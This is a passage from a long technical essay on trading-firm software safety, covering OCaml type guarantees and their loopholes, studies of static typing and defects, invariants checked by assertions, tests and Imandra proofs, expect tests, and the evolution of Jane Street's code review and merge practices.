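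A rule about a total can be broken even when each order is acceptable on its own. If a firm wants no more than 100,000 shares on offer at once, two orders for 60,000 each would exceed the limit together. Wayne's *Constructive vs Predicative Data* lists constrained sums among the properties that new information can make false, and such properties are difficult to build into a data type. In OCaml, the practical solution is to use an abstract type for the whole set of open orders, with an `add` function that calculates the new total and refuses an order that exceeds the limit. The type guarantees that strategies can't add an order any other way. A reviewer still has to check the addition itself, which is ordinary code, and every order has to pass through one place, which may slow the system down. A second program on another machine would have its own set of orders, so the two programs could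 exceed the limit together. Some specialized languages can put a sum into a type, but then the programmer has to supply a proof.

### Ways around the compiler

OCaml's standard library has a function, `Obj.magic`, that makes the compiler treat a value as whatever type the surrounding code requires, without converting it. A `Percentage.t` of 2 becomes a `Fraction.t` of 2, and the $50 share costs $150 again. If a programmer uses it to treat a whole number as text, the program may crash or corrupt its own memory. A single use can therefore undermine guarantees in code that nobody has changed. The name is easy to search for, so a firm can block any diff that contains it or send the diff to extra reviewers.

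Other gaps are harder to notice. Minsky and Weeks warn that OCaml's built-in way of saving and reading back values can crash a program if the programmer gets the type of the saved data wrong. They also connected OCaml to C and C++ libraries to receive market data, and the OCaml compiler has to rely on the programmer's description of that foreign code. The `:>` in `raise_price` also discards the unit, after which the compiler treats the fraction like any other number.

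Programmers are more likely to use such exits if the types annoy them. King's *Types as axioms* describes how, in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with optional types, programmers who see the checker as an obstacle override it so often that it rarely catches anything interesting, which confirms their low opinion of it. This is one reason to keep types simple. Another is that people with little training need to read them. Minsky's list of lessons for students, on Jane Street's blog, includes both the maxim about illegal states and the advice to avoid "complex type-hackery".

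### When the rules change

Wayne describes two ways to keep bad data out of a program. In the constructive approach, the programmer designs the data so that only valid values can exist, as in the order with four forms. In the predicative approach, the type allows all 32 combinations, and a function called a predicate tests whether a given order is one of the valid four. Wayne prefers the constructive approach where it is feasible, partly because most languages check types automatically, while programmers have to remember when to run a predicate.

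Construction has drawbacks, as the order example shows. In the first version, `order.exchange_number` gave the exchange number. The second version needs a function with a branch for each status, and more code means more places for bugs. A construction can also leave out valid cases. If an exchange fills part of an order and the firm then cancels the rest, the order has both a fill price and a cancel reason, and none of the forms can hold both. Predicates make it easier to add rules, since a programmer can add a condition without redesigning the data. In an earlier essay, *Making Illegal States Unrepresentable* (Computer Things, 2020), Wayne invites readers to try this with a contact list that keeps gaining rules.

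Goedecke's *'Make invalid states unrepresentable' considered harmful* argues from such cases that software should have as few hard constraints as possible. One of its examples is an app marketplace in which every app must go from draft to review to publication. Sooner or later someone will ask the engineers to restore a partner's wrongly rejected app without a new submission, which a system that strictly enforces this sequence would prevent. Trading firms have similar emergencies and may have only minutes to deal with them.

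For types inside one program, the compiler provides much of the help a programmer needs to change them safely. If a programmer adds a form for orders that the firm cancelled after a partial fill, the compiler lists the functions where the programmer must decide how to handle it. The looser record would have accepted these orders without any change, but a function written on the assumption that cancelled orders never traded would have kept giving wrong positions. How much the compiler helps depends on how the programmer makes the change. If the programmer instead adds a field for the filled shares to the existing `Cancelled` form, the compiler lists the places that create cancelled orders, but a function that ignores the details with `Cancelled _` still compiles.

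Goedecke objects less to types of this kind than his title suggests. He likes type signatures, and he measures how hard a constraint is by how difficult it is to undo. His main examples are databases and the messages that programs send each other, where a change may require moving stored data or upgrading many programs in the right order. He mentions that Google's message format once let programmers mark a field as required, but Google dropped this in the next version.

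This part of the objection does apply to Jane Street, because its tools generate message formats directly from OCaml types. If one program starts to send `Partly_filled` before the others support it, they can't read the message. The firm's `Percent` module shows one way to deal with this. When the firm introduced a third version of the module's text format in November 2022, it kept the second as the default to avoid breaking existing code, and asked programmers to choose the third explicitly in new code. Old and new programs can then work together, but reviewers have to keep more than one version in mind.

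*Posts tagged types* summarizes King's reply to a related complaint, which is that static types let programmers specify how much a component needs to know about its input and leave the rest open. For example, a program that only forwards orders to the right exchange could read the symbol and pass everything else along unchanged.

Data from outside the firm may break the rules, however carefully the programmers chose them. *Don't throw away invalid data* argues that strict systems reject and discard information people need, and it recommends a variant with one form for valid data and another for invalid data. Suppose an exchange reports a fill for an order that the program has recorded as cancelled. The firm probably owns those shares, so the program should keep the message. It could use a form called `Unexpected`, and the compiler would then require every function that lists the forms to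 include a line for `Unexpected`, such as one that stops trading and alerts a person.

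## Whether typed languages reduce defects and reviewing effort

The case for OCaml at Jane Street is that typed code has fewer defects, takes less effort to review, and makes trading safer. Each of these claims can be true without the others. If the compiler only rejects mistakes that the first test run would have exposed, the programmer saves time but the reviewer sees the same faults as before. Reviewers who find typed code pleasant to read may finish sooner and still miss a limit set to the wrong value.

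In the earlier formula, fewer defects would mean a lower *p*, the share of submitted changes that are bad. Easier reviewing might lower *b*, the share of bad changes the approver lets through, or it might only save the approver's time.

### Bug fixes in 729 projects

The most widely discussed evidence on defects comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github* (Ray, Posnett and colleagues, 2014) examined 729 projects with about 1.5 million commits (saved changes) in 17 languages, not including OCaml. It counted a commit as a bug fix if the message contained a word such as "error", "fix" or "flaw". It then compared the number of fixes in each language, adjusting for each project's age, size, number of developers and number of commits.

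Ray and colleagues found that eleven languages differed significantly from the average in bug fixes. Haskell and Scala, which are typed functional languages like OCaml, had fewer, while C++ and Python had more. The researchers called the effect small and described it as an association, but many readers took it as proof that the language causes the difference.

*On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2019) found serious errors in the data. The earliest "TypeScript" commit dated from 2003, years before the language existed, because many `.ts` files were translations into human languages. Only 16 of the 41 TypeScript projects contained any TypeScript. In V8, which is written mostly in C++, most of the recorded commits were to JavaScript tests for C++ bugs, so the analysis attributed bugs in C++ code to JavaScript.

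The keyword search was also unreliable. Ten professional developers checked a sample of 400 commits, and 36% of the supposed bug fixes were something else. One commit counted as a fix because its message mentioned "infix operators". The number of statistical comparisons was another problem, because 16 comparisons with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each give a 56% chance of at least one false alarm.

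Six of the eleven associations disappeared when Berger and colleagues cleaned the data, and a seventh, Scala's, disappeared when they allowed for mislabelled commits. The table gives the estimates for Scala and the four remaining languages as percentages.

| Language | Static types | Bug fixes against the average, Ray and colleagues | Bug fixes against the average, Berger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
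| C++ | yes | 26% more | 17% more |
| Haskell | yes | 21% fewer | 11% fewer |
| Clojure | no | 25% fewer | 14% fewer |
| Ruby | no | 14% fewer | 8% fewer |
| Scala | yes | 24% fewer | 12% fewer, not significant |

The four remaining languages show no pattern that favours static types. Even for C++ and Clojure, the two extremes, the model's predicted ranges of bug fixes for a single project overlap substantially.

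Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019), in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, replied that they had corrected the TypeScript error in their 2017 version, and that Berger's team had corrected too strictly for multiple comparisons. They also pointed out that functional languages still did better after Berger's team regrouped the languages. Berger, Maj and colleagues (2019) answered in *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* with a list of 20 flaws, only eight of which they had been able to correct. They doubt that GitHub data can settle the question.

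OCaml is a functional language with static types. In the regrouped figures, such languages had 24% fewer bug fixes than average, and functional languages without static types had 16% fewer, before any allowance for mislabelled commits. Part of the advantage may therefore come from another feature of functional languages, such as values that don't change by default, or from the people who choose them. *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021), a later reanalysis, found that the effect of a language varied considerably with other conditions, so the data gave no simple general answer.

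Bug fixes are a poor measure of defects because a team that looks hard for bugs will fix more of them. Bogner and Merkel (2022), in another paper called *To Type or Not to Type*, compared TypeScript projects with projects in JavaScript, the same language without static types. Bug fixes made up about 21% of commits in the TypeScript projects and 13% in the JavaScript ones. Static types are very unlikely to have caused all the extra bugs, so the teams or projects probably differed in other ways.

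### Bugs that a type checker would have caught

Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, tested type checkers on known bugs instead of comparing teams. They took 400 bugs that programmers had fixed in 398 public JavaScript projects. For each bug, they went back to the version just before the fix, added type annotations around the faulty lines, and ran two type checkers, Flow and TypeScript. Each checker reported an error for 60 of the bugs, or 15% (confidence interval 11.5% to 18.5%).

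The strength of the type system made a large difference. TypeScript 2.0, which could track values that might be empty, caught 22 more of these bugs than the previous version. OCaml programmers get a similar check from `option`. But 78% of the bugs that neither checker could detect came from code that didn't do what its specification required. A stronger type system would help with these only if programmers could express the requirement as a type.

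The 15% figure is probably too low an estimate of all the mistakes that types prevent, because the sample excludes mistakes that programmers noticed before sharing the code. However, the researchers knew where each bug was when they chose their annotations, whereas a working programmer has to choose them in advance. Half of the projects had fewer than about 1,700 lines, and many of them probably had no reviewer.

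If the figure did apply to a firm with careful reviewers, the gain would be modest. In the earlier example, the careful reader approved 20 bad changes and 855 good ones. A type checker that stopped 15% of those 20 would leave 17, and the chance that an approved change is bad would fall from 2.3% to 1.9%. The gain may still be worth a lot to a firm if one of the three changes it stopped could have sent thousands of wrong orders.

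Studies of Python have found similar results. *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (2025) cites one study in which types could have caught at least 15% of 400 bugs, and a smaller one in which three checkers together detected 35% of 40 bugs without added annotations. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of AI systems that write code, TypeScript also did better than Python, but the gap was not significant in any single period.

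Tang, Alimadadi and Sumner (2026), in *From Logic to Toolchains*, studied 633 bugs from 16 TypeScript projects. Only four were runtime crashes and 75 were type errors, but 172 were faults in build tools or configuration. Tang and colleagues conclude that static typing has shifted fragility towards build systems and tools. Their percentages can't establish this, because if types remove one kind of bug, the other kinds make up a larger share of the total even when their numbers stay the same. Two projects also accounted for 72 of the 172 tool and configuration faults. The finding is still relevant to trading firms, which can lose money through a wrong setting as easily as through wrong code. Another 52 bugs were cases the programmer forgot to handle, and OCaml's check for missing cases might have caught some of them.

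### Reading and repairing typed code

Controlled experiments can show whether types help a person who has to understand somebody else's program. In *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability*, Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues (2013) gave programmers nine tasks in Java, which has static types, and nine matching tasks in Groovy, which served as Java without the types. Thirty-three people finished, most of them students. Half began with Java and half with Groovy, because people are usually faster the second time.

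Participants took an average of 94 minutes in total on the Java tasks and 130 on the Groovy tasks. Java was faster in six of the nine pairs. The gap was widest for repairing type errors, where one task took about four minutes in Java and more than 15 in Groovy. Participants also tended to switch between files more often in Groovy, which fits the idea that types save a reader from searching the rest of the program.

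Hanenberg and colleagues found no benefit for semantic errors, where the program has valid types but does the wrong thing. The compiler does not detect these errors, so the reviewer has to find them. The advantage on the other tasks may be larger than in ordinary work, because the researchers had removed documentation and renamed variables so that the names gave no hint of the types.

Flint, Dyer and Sharif (2026), in *Do Developers Read Type Information?*, came closer to testing review itself. They tracked the eyes of 22 people, most of them undergraduates, who read TypeScript programs with and without type annotations. The participants had to explain what four of the programs did and find the bugs in four others. They gave correct explanations in 28 of 44 attempts with annotations and in 28 of 44 without. They correctly described the cause of the bug in 16 of 44 attempts with annotations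 and in 15 of 44 without. They did not look more often at the lines where the annotations appeared, although most said that annotations help them understand code.

This is weak evidence against the idea that readers use types as documentation. Only 22 people took part, ten of them had little experience with TypeScript, and some programs had very uneven numbers of readers for their two versions. For example, 17 people saw one of the buggy programs with annotations and only five saw it without. The experiment also didn't test the main benefit Jane Street hopes for. A reviewer who knows that the compiler has ruled out a filled order without a price can skip checking for one without looking at any annotation. OCaml programmers often leave annotations out because the compiler can infer most types.

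### Rust and C++ in Android

The best figures on code review in industry come from Google. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compares changes to the Android operating system in C++ and in Rust, a strongly typed language that prevents most mistakes in handling memory. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Among medium and large changes, programmers withdrew merged Rust changes about a quarter as often as merged C++ changes.

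Such a withdrawal, or rollback, often means that reviewers approved a bad change. The rollback rate is therefore a rough guide to how often bad changes get through review. It also makes it less likely that Google's reviewers simply read Rust code less carefully. But it can't show whether programmers made fewer mistakes in Rust or reviewers caught more of them.

The gap may have other explanations. Google didn't assign the work at random, and a 50-line change to an old C++ component that many others depend on may be riskier than a 50-line change to a new Rust component. Many programmers contributed in both languages, but those who chose to learn Rust may have been unusually careful or skilled. Familiarity with the language matters too. Rust's review times improved markedly between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suspects that the Android team had become better at Rust. He gives no sample sizes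 or margins of error. Comparing each programmer's Rust changes with the same programmer's C++ changes to similar components would remove some of these doubts.

The result is also hard to apply to OCaml. C++ has static types too, so Google was comparing a stricter language with a looser one, and much of the difference may come from how they handle memory. Google estimates 0.2 memory-related security flaws per million lines of Rust, against about 1,000 for C and C++. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about 5 million lines, which Google caught before release. Even if the true Rust rate were ten times higher, the rate for C and C++ would still be about 500 times as high. But OCaml, Java and Python all manage memory automatically, so a firm that wanted only this benefit could get most of it from Python.

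### Firms that trade with C++ and Python

Most of the public evidence that typed functional languages make trading safer is testimony from the firms that use them. Minsky and Weeks had chosen OCaml themselves, and their firm, Jane Street, uses its reputation for OCaml to attract programmers. They do know the systems far better than any outsider, and the firm backed its opinion with an expensive rewrite. But firms seldom publish their trading errors, so outsiders can't compare Jane Street's record with a competitor's.

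Some of those competitors, including Optiver, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading, are very successful and rely heavily on C++ and Python, so a firm evidently doesn't need OCaml to survive in this business. Their success doesn't prove that the language makes no difference, because a firm that earns $5 billion a year could lose $25 million to faulty code and still look excellent from outside. C++ programmers can also give percentages and fractions separate types if they take the trouble, so the languages differ partly in how much care they require from programmers.

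A firm that uses OCaml has to train most of its new programmers in the language and build many of its own tools. A firm willing to do this may also be careful in other ways, which could explain its record. Jane Street was careful before it adopted OCaml, since senior traders were already reading the VBA code. Ray and colleagues similarly warned that their own results might reflect "the preference of certain personality types for functional, static languages".

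Language and culture may also depend on each other. If OCaml let Jane Street's partners keep reading the code as the firm grew, it contributed to safety, but it might do little for a firm where nobody wanted to read the code.

### Separating the language from the culture

To isolate the effect of the language, a firm would have to vary the language and keep the people and the review rules the same. Jane Street could start with its own records, because it has millions of lines in both OCaml and Python, but it would have to compare similar programs, since it uses the two languages largely for different work. For new internal tools that would suit either language, it could choose the language at random and then record the review hours, the faults reviewers found and the faults that appeared later.

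The firm could measure *b* directly by planting faults, because large losses are too rare for a count to be useful. Programmers would write the same changes in both languages, some correct and some with faults copied from real incidents, such as a wrong unit or a forgotten limit. They would first compile the changes and count the faults the compiler rejected. Reviewers would then read the remaining changes, each in a randomly chosen language, without knowing which were faulty.

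Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. If reviewers approved 40% of the faulty changes in one language and 30% in the other, the firm would need about 360 reviews of faulty changes in each language for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 30 reviewers, each would have to read 24 faulty changes, mixed with enough good ones to keep the reviewers from expecting a fault every time. A firm that works mainly in C++ would have to repeat the experiment with its own reviewers, because Jane Street's have had years of practice reading OCaml.

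## Invariants written as assertions, tests and proofs

OCaml's types can't easily express a rule about a total, such as a limit on all the shares a firm might end up owning, so programmers have to write it as an invariant instead. An invariant is a statement that must hold throughout a program's run, which programmers normally take to mean between one complete step and the next. It may be false partway through a step. When an order trades, for example, a program may add the shares to its position just before it removes them from its open orders, and in between the sum of the two is too high.

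One example of an invariant is the rule that a firm's open orders plus its position never exceed a limit. The position is the number of shares the firm owns, and open orders are those that can still trade. For simplicity, this example assumes that the firm buys shares in only one company and never sells.

A limit of 10,000 shares is a risk limit that somebody has chosen. The invariant requires the program to stay within that limit, whether or not the number is sensible. A test case covers a single situation. For example, with 4,000 shares and an open order for 6,000, the program must refuse to buy one more. A program that never sends an order satisfies the position rule, so invariants are usually only part of a specification, which also describes what the program should do, including which orders it should send.

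### One rule in four forms

The shortest form is a comment, which the compiler ignores:

```ocaml
(* position + open buy orders must never exceed the limit *)
```

It tells a reviewer what the author intended, but it can become false after any later edit without anyone noticing. An assertion makes the running program check the rule:

```ocaml
let within_limit s = s.position + s.open_buys <= s.limit

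let buy s n =
  let next = { s with open_buys = s.open_buys + n } in
  assert (within_limit next);
  send_order n;
  next
```

If the new total is too high, OCaml raises an exception before the order leaves. The firm's earlier orders stay in the market, so somebody has to decide whether the program should cancel them, carry on or stop. OCaml's `-noassert` compiler option removes assertions, so a reviewer needs to know whether the firm builds its programs with it.

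In a property-based test, the computer makes up the situations. The programmer writes a generator, which produces random sequences of events such as requests to buy, fills and cancellations, and the test checks the rule after each event:

```ocaml
let%test_unit "total stays within the limit" =
  Quickcheck.test random_events ~f:(fun events ->
    ignore (List.fold events ~init:start ~f:(fun s event ->
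      let s = step s event in
      assert (within_limit s);
      s)))
```

Here `step` is the program's response to one event. Ten thousand random sequences will include many that no programmer would have thought of, but they are a tiny share of all possible sequences.

A theorem covers all of them. This one is in the language of Imandra, a theorem prover that works on a subset of OCaml:

```ocaml
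theorem step_keeps_limit s event =
  within_limit s ==> within_limit (step s event)
```

The arrow means "implies". In Imandra, as Passmore, Cruanes and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Imandra Automated Reasoning System (system description)*, a theorem is a function that returns true or false, and a proof establishes that it returns true for every input. For a simple program, the proof has one step for each kind of event:

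- The program accepts a request to buy *n* shares only if position + open orders + *n* ≤ limit, so the new total is within the limit.
- A fill of *k* shares adds *k* to the position and takes *k* off the open orders, so the total stays the same.
- A cancellation of *k* shares lowers the total by *k*.

A program that starts with no shares and no orders satisfies the rule, and each event preserves it, so the rule holds after any number of events.

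| Form | Who checks it | When | Cases covered | What the reviewer still has to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | A reader | During review, if at all | Those the reader thinks of | All code that changes the position or the orders |
| Assertion | The running program | Each time it reaches that line | Those that occur | The rule, where the assertion stands, and what happens if it fails |
| Property-based test | A computer running the tests | Before release | Thousands of random ones | The rule and the generator |
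| Theorem | A theorem prover | Before release | All that the model allows | The rule, the model and its assumptions |

### An order that is only half cancelled

All four forms depend on what "open" means. Suppose the limit is 10,000 shares and the firm owns 4,000, with an open order for 6,000 more. The program sends a cancellation and stops counting the order before the exchange has confirmed the cancellation.

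| Event | Total by the program's count | True total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The program sends the cancellation | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| The exchange fills the order before the cancellation arrives | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| The program, still unaware of the fill, orders another 6,000 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| News of the fill arrives | 16,000 | 16,000 |

The assertion in `buy` passes, because the program's count is exactly 10,000 when it sends the second order. The property-based test finds the fault only if its generator can produce a fill after a cancellation request. If the theorem's model allows fills only for orders the program still counts as open, a prover can prove the theorem in that model even though the real firm ends up with 16,000 shares.

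The remedy is to count an order as open until the exchange confirms that it is gone. A late fill report then does no harm, because the shares count toward the total whether the order is open or filled. But the firm can't reuse that part of its limit while it waits, which matters to a market maker that constantly replaces its orders.

The rule has another gap. If a manager lowers the limit to 8,000 while the firm owns 9,000 shares, the total exceeds the limit through no error in the program. *Constructive vs Predicative Data* distinguishes invalid data, which should never exist, from undesirable data, which a program must be able to represent in order to correct it. The excess position is undesirable data, and an assertion that stopped the program would prevent it from selling the excess. A more accurate rule is that the program never sends a buy order that would take the total above the current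 limit.

### Expect tests

A programmer who repairs the cancellation fault has to convince reviewers that the repair works. At Jane Street, this would probably involve an expect test, which stores a program's printed output beside the code that produced it. Jane Street's *Testing with expectations* describes the procedure:

1. The programmer writes a scenario that prints something, followed by an empty block, `[%expect {| |}]`.
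2. The first run fails, because the output doesn't match the empty block. The tool shows the difference and writes a copy of the file, with a name ending in `.corrected`, in which the block contains the actual output.
3. The programmer reads the output and, if it is right, copies the corrected file over the original.
4. Later runs compare the new output with the stored output and fail with a diff if the two differ.

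Nobody has to work out the expected output by hand, so the reading in step 3 is very important. If the programmer accepts a wrong output, the test will pass while the fault remains and fail when somebody fixes it.

Jane Street uses this deliberately to fix bugs in two stages. One feature adds a test that records the wrong behaviour, and a second feature corrects the code. For the cancellation fault, the second feature might change the stored output like this:

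```diff
  buy 6000   sent      open 6000   total 10000
- cancel     sent      open 0      total 4000
- buy 6000   sent      open 6000   total 10000
+ cancel     sent      open 6000   total 10000
+ buy 6000   refused   open 6000   total 10000
```

The removed lines confirm that the bug behaves as the author believed, and the added lines show that it is gone. If the author submitted the fix and a new test together, reviewers could not tell from the diff whether the test would have failed before the fix. The wrong output in the first feature needs a comment, or a colleague may mistake it for the intended behaviour.

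The code change behind this diff might be a single word whose effect depends on functions in several other files. The printed lines show that effect directly, so a trader with little programming training can judge it. They can also reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. Jane Street's *The joy of expect tests* describes a program that keeps an order book, the list of open orders on an exchange. A few handwritten checks cover the price and direction of an order. If a later edit changes an order's size from 1 to 100, these checks still pass, but an expect test that prints the whole book fails and shows the new size.

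Printing everything can make faults easy to miss, though. Suppose a programmer adds a timestamp to every printed order, which changes 2,000 lines of stored output, and on one of those lines a size also changes from 1 to 100. The programmer can accept the new output with a keyboard shortcut, and a reviewer who has seen fifty harmless lines may well skip the rest. Jane Street warns that unfiltered output buries the reader in irrelevant detail, and recommends printing only what matters, concisely. But if the programmer leaves out the size to keep the output short, the output will no longer reveal the fault. It would be safer to add the timestamps in a separate feature and have a script confirm that nothing else in the output differs.

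Most of Jane Street's tests are expect tests, with property-based tests complementing them in places. An expect test covers only the scenarios someone wrote, so it can't prove that an invariant always holds. A reviewer who relied only on the printed output would miss any fault that those scenarios don't reach.

### Proofs about exchanges and dark pools

Most published proofs about trading systems concern the venues where firms trade. The best-known work comes from Denis Ignatovich and Grant Passmore at Aesthetic Integration, a London company now called Imandra after its theorem prover. *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms, Progress and Prospects* (Passmore, 2017) describes the company's work on trading venues and treats the verification of trading algorithms as future work. Venues are easier to verify because they publish many of their rules and fairness between orders is easier to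 define than a good trade.

One of their first subjects was UBS's dark pool, a private venue that doesn't display its orders. In January 2015, the bank agreed to pay $14 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission allegations about the pool. Ignatovich and Passmore (2015), in *Case Study*, turned UBS's public description of its rules into a model of about 800 lines, then asked whether the ranking of orders was transitive, meaning that if order A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C.

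Imandra found three orders, all at the same price, for which this fails. Order 1 is an ordinary order. Orders 2 and 3 are conditional indications, which are tentative orders that the sender must confirm.

- Order 1 ranks above order 2, because they arrived at the same time and ordinary orders take priority.
- Order 2 ranks above order 3, because size comes before time between two conditional indications, and order 2 is larger.
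- Order 3 ranks above order 1, because it arrived earlier.

No sorted list can satisfy all three rankings. Each of the underlying rules looks reasonable, so a reader could approve them separately. The problem appears only when the rules are combined.

This result refutes a property rather than proving one, and it applies to a written description of UBS's system. Ignatovich and Passmore had not seen the software or consulted the bank, and they called the description ambiguous. The real system might, for example, have kept ordinary orders and conditional indications in separate lists. They also formulated a rule against orders priced in fractions of a cent, which were one of the Commission's complaints, but did not report a proof of it. The study was their winning entry in a competition held by UBS, so they had a reason to present their product favourably.

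They did prove that a client's identity has no influence on the price of a trade in a model of the SIX Swiss Exchange, which they built from its public trading guide. Ignatovich and Passmore's *Transparent Order Priority and Pricing* describes the first attempt. It compared two states of the exchange in which the best buy and sell orders were the same except for the clients' identities, and required the same price in both. Imandra found a counterexample within seconds. The best orders were market orders, which name no price, and only one of the two states had a sell order at 80.74 elsewhere in the order book. The prices could therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the clients. The rule had been misstated, and Passmore reported in 2017 that the property held after a correction.

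Lin, Abdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Imandra CodeLogician*, examined a Python program based on the London Stock Exchange's auction rules. In such an auction, the exchange collects orders and then matches them all at once. An order due to expire during the collection must survive until after the matching, so the program moved its expiry to one clock tick after the planned matching time. Another feature could delay the matching by one tick. Each feature worked alone, but together they could make the order expire at the moment of the match. Imandra had extended the exchange's rules for this example, so the failure is not evidence of a fault at the exchange.

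Lin and colleagues also proved two rules about the exchange's fees, including that the fee for an order that must trade immediately or lapse is exactly one penny higher than for the same order left open for the day. The proof covers every input to the Imandra model, but it applies to the Python program only if the program was translated faithfully into Imandra's language, and a language model helped with that translation.

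A model and a program can also differ in how they do arithmetic. Imandra's models can store prices as exact fractions, so that 42.11 becomes 4211/100, whereas many programs use decimal numbers that the computer rounds. Lin and colleagues found that rounding was one of the faults in a program for settling debts between several parties. The balances should have added up to exactly zero but sometimes didn't.

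Passmore (2024), in *Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra*, recommends two further steps to check the live system against a proved design. Engineers generate tests from the model and run them on the live software, and they search trading records for behaviour the model doesn't allow. Both steps can expose differences but can't prove that there are none.

Researchers have narrowed this gap by running the same program they proved correct. *Verified Double Sided Auctions for Financial Markets* (2021) used Coq, a tool for writing machine-checked proofs, to verify rules for matching buyers with sellers, and then extracted working OCaml and Haskell programs from the proofs. The project took about 750 lemmas and theorems and 12,000 lines of Coq. According to one theorem, certain conditions on fairness, price and volume determine how many shares each order trades. Anyone with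 an exchange's data can therefore run the verified program on the same orders and compare the volumes. If the volumes differ for any order, the exchange's matching breaks at least one of the conditions. This check doesn't require the exchange's code, but it applies only to auctions that are supposed to meet those conditions.

### Rules that are too strong or too weak

The first rule for the Swiss exchange was too strong because it forbade legitimate price differences. Such mistakes tend to come to light when the prover finds a counterexample and somebody has to explain it. Passmore and colleagues expect flaws in both the models and the rules, so they usually search for counterexamples before they attempt a proof.

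A rule that is too weak causes no such alarm. If "open orders" leaves out those awaiting cancellation, an assertion, a test and a proof can all succeed. Reviewers may even become less careful as a result, because a passing test or a completed proof looks the same whether the rule is right or wrong. A missing rule is even harder to notice. The position rule, for example, doesn't cover an order's direction or price.

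Firms can't simply copy their list of rules from regulators. *Formal verification of trading in financial markets* (2019) notes that regulators' guidelines for matching algorithms are usually incomplete as specifications, and that nobody has formally shown that they are consistent with each other. Rules about a firm's own strategy have to come from the people who know its purpose.

Imandra can help these people find gaps by dividing all possible inputs into regions in which a program behaves the same way, without anyone having to state a rule first. Lin and colleagues found six regions for the London exchange's fee on a trade, few enough that a reviewer could consider whether each makes sense. A larger program can have far too many regions to review this way.

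The reader also has to interpret the result correctly. Lin and colleagues describe a £1,000 trade on which a minimum charge of £0.11 replaces a calculated fee of £0.045. They give the resulting rate as 11 basis points, 24 times the normal rate. The correct figures are 1.1 basis points and about 2.4 times. The prover could not detect this error because the sentence was not part of the model.

A firm can test its list of invariants by planting faults, just as it can test its reviewers. If programmers change a copy of the program so that it buys when it should sell, and every assertion, test and proof still passes, the list lacks a rule about trade direction. Programmers can only plant faults they have thought of, so this method can miss other gaps in the list.

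## Small diffs and the record of what each reviewer has read

A reviewer can more easily tell whether a new case in a `match` is right, or whether a list of invariants is incomplete, when thirty lines have changed than when three thousand have. For years, though, Jane Street's reviewers read changes in large batches.

Jane Street said that in its earliest code reviews, a small group read every line of a handful of its riskiest systems. They read a new program from beginning to end, and for a later release they read a diff from the last version they had checked. They tracked this in log files that they updated by hand. Programmers asked for a review only when a system was nearly finished. In 2009 the firm replaced the log files with a tool called `cr`. By then it already wanted smaller reviews every few days.

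### From batches to separate features

The new tool kept better records, but the firm still reviewed changes in batches. Someone quickly looked over a set of changes, and the firm then combined them in one branch, a separate line of versions. Several people read each file in the branch, asked for corrections and read again until the whole branch was ready to release. According to Jane Street, one cycle took between a couple of weeks and three months.

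When changes were batched, reviewers had to keep many unrelated changes in mind at once, and the slowest change delayed all the others. Anyone who refused a bad change or wanted to improve one small part held up everyone's work. Jane Street admits that this pressure sometimes led it to release code that wasn't really ready.

Around 2013 the firm reorganized `cr` around features, so that each change had its own review. Releases then went out every week, and a feature that wasn't ready waited for a later one. The post-trade group, which settles trades and keeps the firm's books, also became faster after it adopted features, even though it was reviewing much more code. The firm's figures show that releases became more frequent, but Jane Street published no count of faults before and after the switch, so the claim that releases became safer rests on the argument about pressure.

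Features also made it practical to keep changes small. Jane Street reported that by about 2017 most changes ranged from ten to a few hundred lines. Jane Street's earlier published list of work in progress on Iron contains 13 features with a median size of 24 lines. Ten have fewer than 50 lines, but the largest has 979, or 61% of the total, so most of the reading was still in one big diff.

A programmer can divide a large change into a chain of features, each building on the one before. For the one-second rule, the first feature could store the time of each price, the second could add and test a function that calculates a price's age, and the third could withdraw the offers. The first two don't affect what the program sends to the market, so the firm could release them early. If releasing an early feature on its own would leave the program half-finished, the firm can release the last feature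 into the one before it, and so on back up the chain, until the complete change enters the shared code in one step.

Jane Street expects its programmers to put reviewing ahead of writing new code, partly because a feature that waits for review is more likely to conflict with someone else's. Common tools make it harder to review code in small steps. *Code Review Can Be Better* (2025), a post from the database company TigerBeetle, mentions that GitHub poorly supports both "stacked" changes, where each small change builds on the one before, and reviews that cover only what has changed since the reviewer last read the code.

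### An approved patch in different code

A patch is a set of edits to apply to a version of the code. Jane Street uses an example with three programmers to explain why a correct patch may not stay correct. Bob writes a feature and Alice reviews it. Meanwhile, the firm releases Carla's feature, which started from the same version, so Bob's edits now have to go into code that Alice never saw.

If Bob and Carla edited different lines, the version control system can combine their work automatically, but the result may be wrong. For example, if Carla made the earlier switch from seconds to milliseconds, Bob's age limit would change meaning even though his diff stayed the same. Alice could prevent this only by locking the shared code while she read, which would stop everyone else from releasing anything. Jane Street instead relies on types and tests to catch such cases.

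A merge can also drop a change that reviewers have approved. In a three-way merge, the system compares each programmer's version with an older version they share. If only one programmer has changed a line since then, the system keeps that change, so the result depends on which older version it uses. Mercurial, the version control system underneath Jane Street's tools, usually uses the latest shared version, and the firm found it easy to construct cases in which changes disappeared without warning.

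In a hypothetical case, the last release has an order limit of 10,000 shares. Ann and Ben both start from that release and copy in a colleague's unfinished draft, which lowers the limit to 5,000. Ann keeps the lower limit, and her reviewers approve it. Ben changes it back to 10,000, so the limit doesn't appear in his diff against the release.

| Older version used for the merge | Limit in that version | Ann's limit | Ben's limit | Limit after the merge |
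|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The release | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

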